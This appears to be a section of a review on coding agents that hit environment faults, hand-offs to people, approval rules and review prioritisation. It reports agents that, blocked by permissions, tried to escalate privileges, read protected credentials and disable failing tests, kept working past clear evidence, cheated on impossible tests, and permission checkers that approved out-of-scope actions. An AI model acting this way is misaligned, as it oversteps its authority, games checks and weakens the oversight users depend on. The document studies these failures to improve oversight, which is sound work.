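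*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a fault in the agent's environment blocks its work. For example, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had to fix a bug in a folder that it had no permission to change. By its fifth step, it had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could help. It then tried to gain those privileges, to read protected credentials and to disable the failing test, and stopped only when it reached its limit of 80 steps.

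Across eight models, agents commonly kept working after they had collected enough evidence to show that a fault required outside help. They collected this evidence in 98.6% of runs with such faults, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 further tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs reached the step limit, although the agents could have ended the task by marking their work as unverified.

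Giving the agent a tool to hand the task to a person, and telling it to use the tool for such faults, cut the share reaching the limit to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence was clear fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible tests when it could flag the task and stop.

The tool had little effect on some models and some problems. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of runs that needed help. On another set of tasks, a reminder from the harness, triggered by patterns such as repeated permission errors, raised the model's handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. Its success rate once the fault was cleared rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The tool also made no significant difference when the reported bug was already fixed. Mehta found that agents usually change the code anyway in that situation.

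Agents can also ask too early. In ten runs with the tool, the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were with GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although that drop is not statistically significant.

A person who takes over needs to know what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, found that 74% of the handover notes contained enough information to act on. Nearly all of them named the fault and the help needed, but 36% left out part of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had finished or tested. The judge had also written some of the notes. It wasn't told who wrote which, but it rated its own highest, so the comparison between models needs some caution.

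### How developers set approval rules

Most coding agents let users decide in advance when a person must be involved. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual options for each tool: allow every use, ask each time or forbid it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, has a more detailed policy. Its agents may edit files in the user's project folders freely but need approval to write elsewhere in the home directory or submit a computing job. One reason is that an agent could otherwise edit its own permission settings.

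Rules like these sort actions mainly by how much damage they could do (L in the acceptance threshold), not by how likely the agent is to be right (p). Developers seem to think similarly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56% would never grant it full administrator rights.

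Individual habits also affect how much developers supervise agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The second figure would probably be higher if developers set their rules by how reliable agents are at each kind of work. Most wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

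Requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone considers the request carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% even of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more without close review. Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and the volunteers may be less careful than they report.

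Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment they also cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit. Letting participants write rules in advance blocked fewer such actions than asking them each time, partly because most of the rules they chose were "ask".

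Automatic approval isn't yet a reliable substitute for review by a person. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the permission checkers in three widely used agents approved 54% to 93% of actions that fell outside the user's request.

### Hard cases

When no tests exist, the user has little more than the agent's usual success rate to judge by. If that rate is 35%, accepting without review saves time only if a wrong patch would waste less than 46 minutes (30 ÷ 0.65). That may be true of a script that someone will run once and check by eye. For anything more important, a person can review the patch or supply a few expected results for the agent to test against. An agent that can't run its tests should keep its changes and state clearly that they are unverified, the response Chen and colleagues count as correct.

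When tests conflict with the request, both a pass and a failure are hard to interpret, and the agent shouldn't decide on its own whether to follow the tests or the request. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests looking for an input on which two plausible readings of a request give different results, then asking a person about that input. For the rule that a customer can order "up to 10" tickets, that means asking whether an order of exactly 10 should go through. In the earlier example, 975 of 2,000 patches were wrong because the agent had misread the request. If questions prevented all of those misreadings and the agent then wrote the right code, its success rate would rise from 35% to 84%.

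Asking a person a question takes time, as any other test does, and interrupts their work. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) collects rules that developers write for their agents, including rules to offer two to four suggested answers with each question and to ask only when the available tools can't settle the matter.

For a change that nobody can undo, L may be so large that no available score justifies acceptance. If a faulty database migration would lose the team 500 hours, the threshold is 99.9%. By the 3/n rule, the team would need about 3,000 similar patches above the chosen score, all correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%. Reducing L is usually more practical. A backup or a gradual release that the team can reverse might cut the loss to five hours and bring the threshold back to 90%. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) describes a system that runs a command,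 records its effects and keeps the result only if a model approves them. This works only for effects that the system can hold back, so it can't undo a sent email or payment.

Reviewers can also have more patches than they can read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. When time is short, the patches to review first are those with the largest expected loss per hour of review:

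priority = (1 − p) × L ÷ R

Suppose a reviewer has two changes to check, and each would take 30 minutes. A change to a payment system has a 95% chance of being right and could lose 40 hours if it is wrong, so its expected loss is two hours. A change to an internal script has a 60% chance of being right and could lose two hours if it is wrong, so its expected loss is 0.8 hours. The reviewer should check the payment change first, even though it is more likely to be right.

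If every patch has the same L and R, this formula puts the patches least likely to be correct first, so the score needs to rank patches well but doesn't have to be calibrated. If the ranking is close to chance, reviewers would do about as well by picking patches at random. They can also leave patches unmerged until someone has time, which delays those patches but avoids treating a full queue as a reason to trust the agent.
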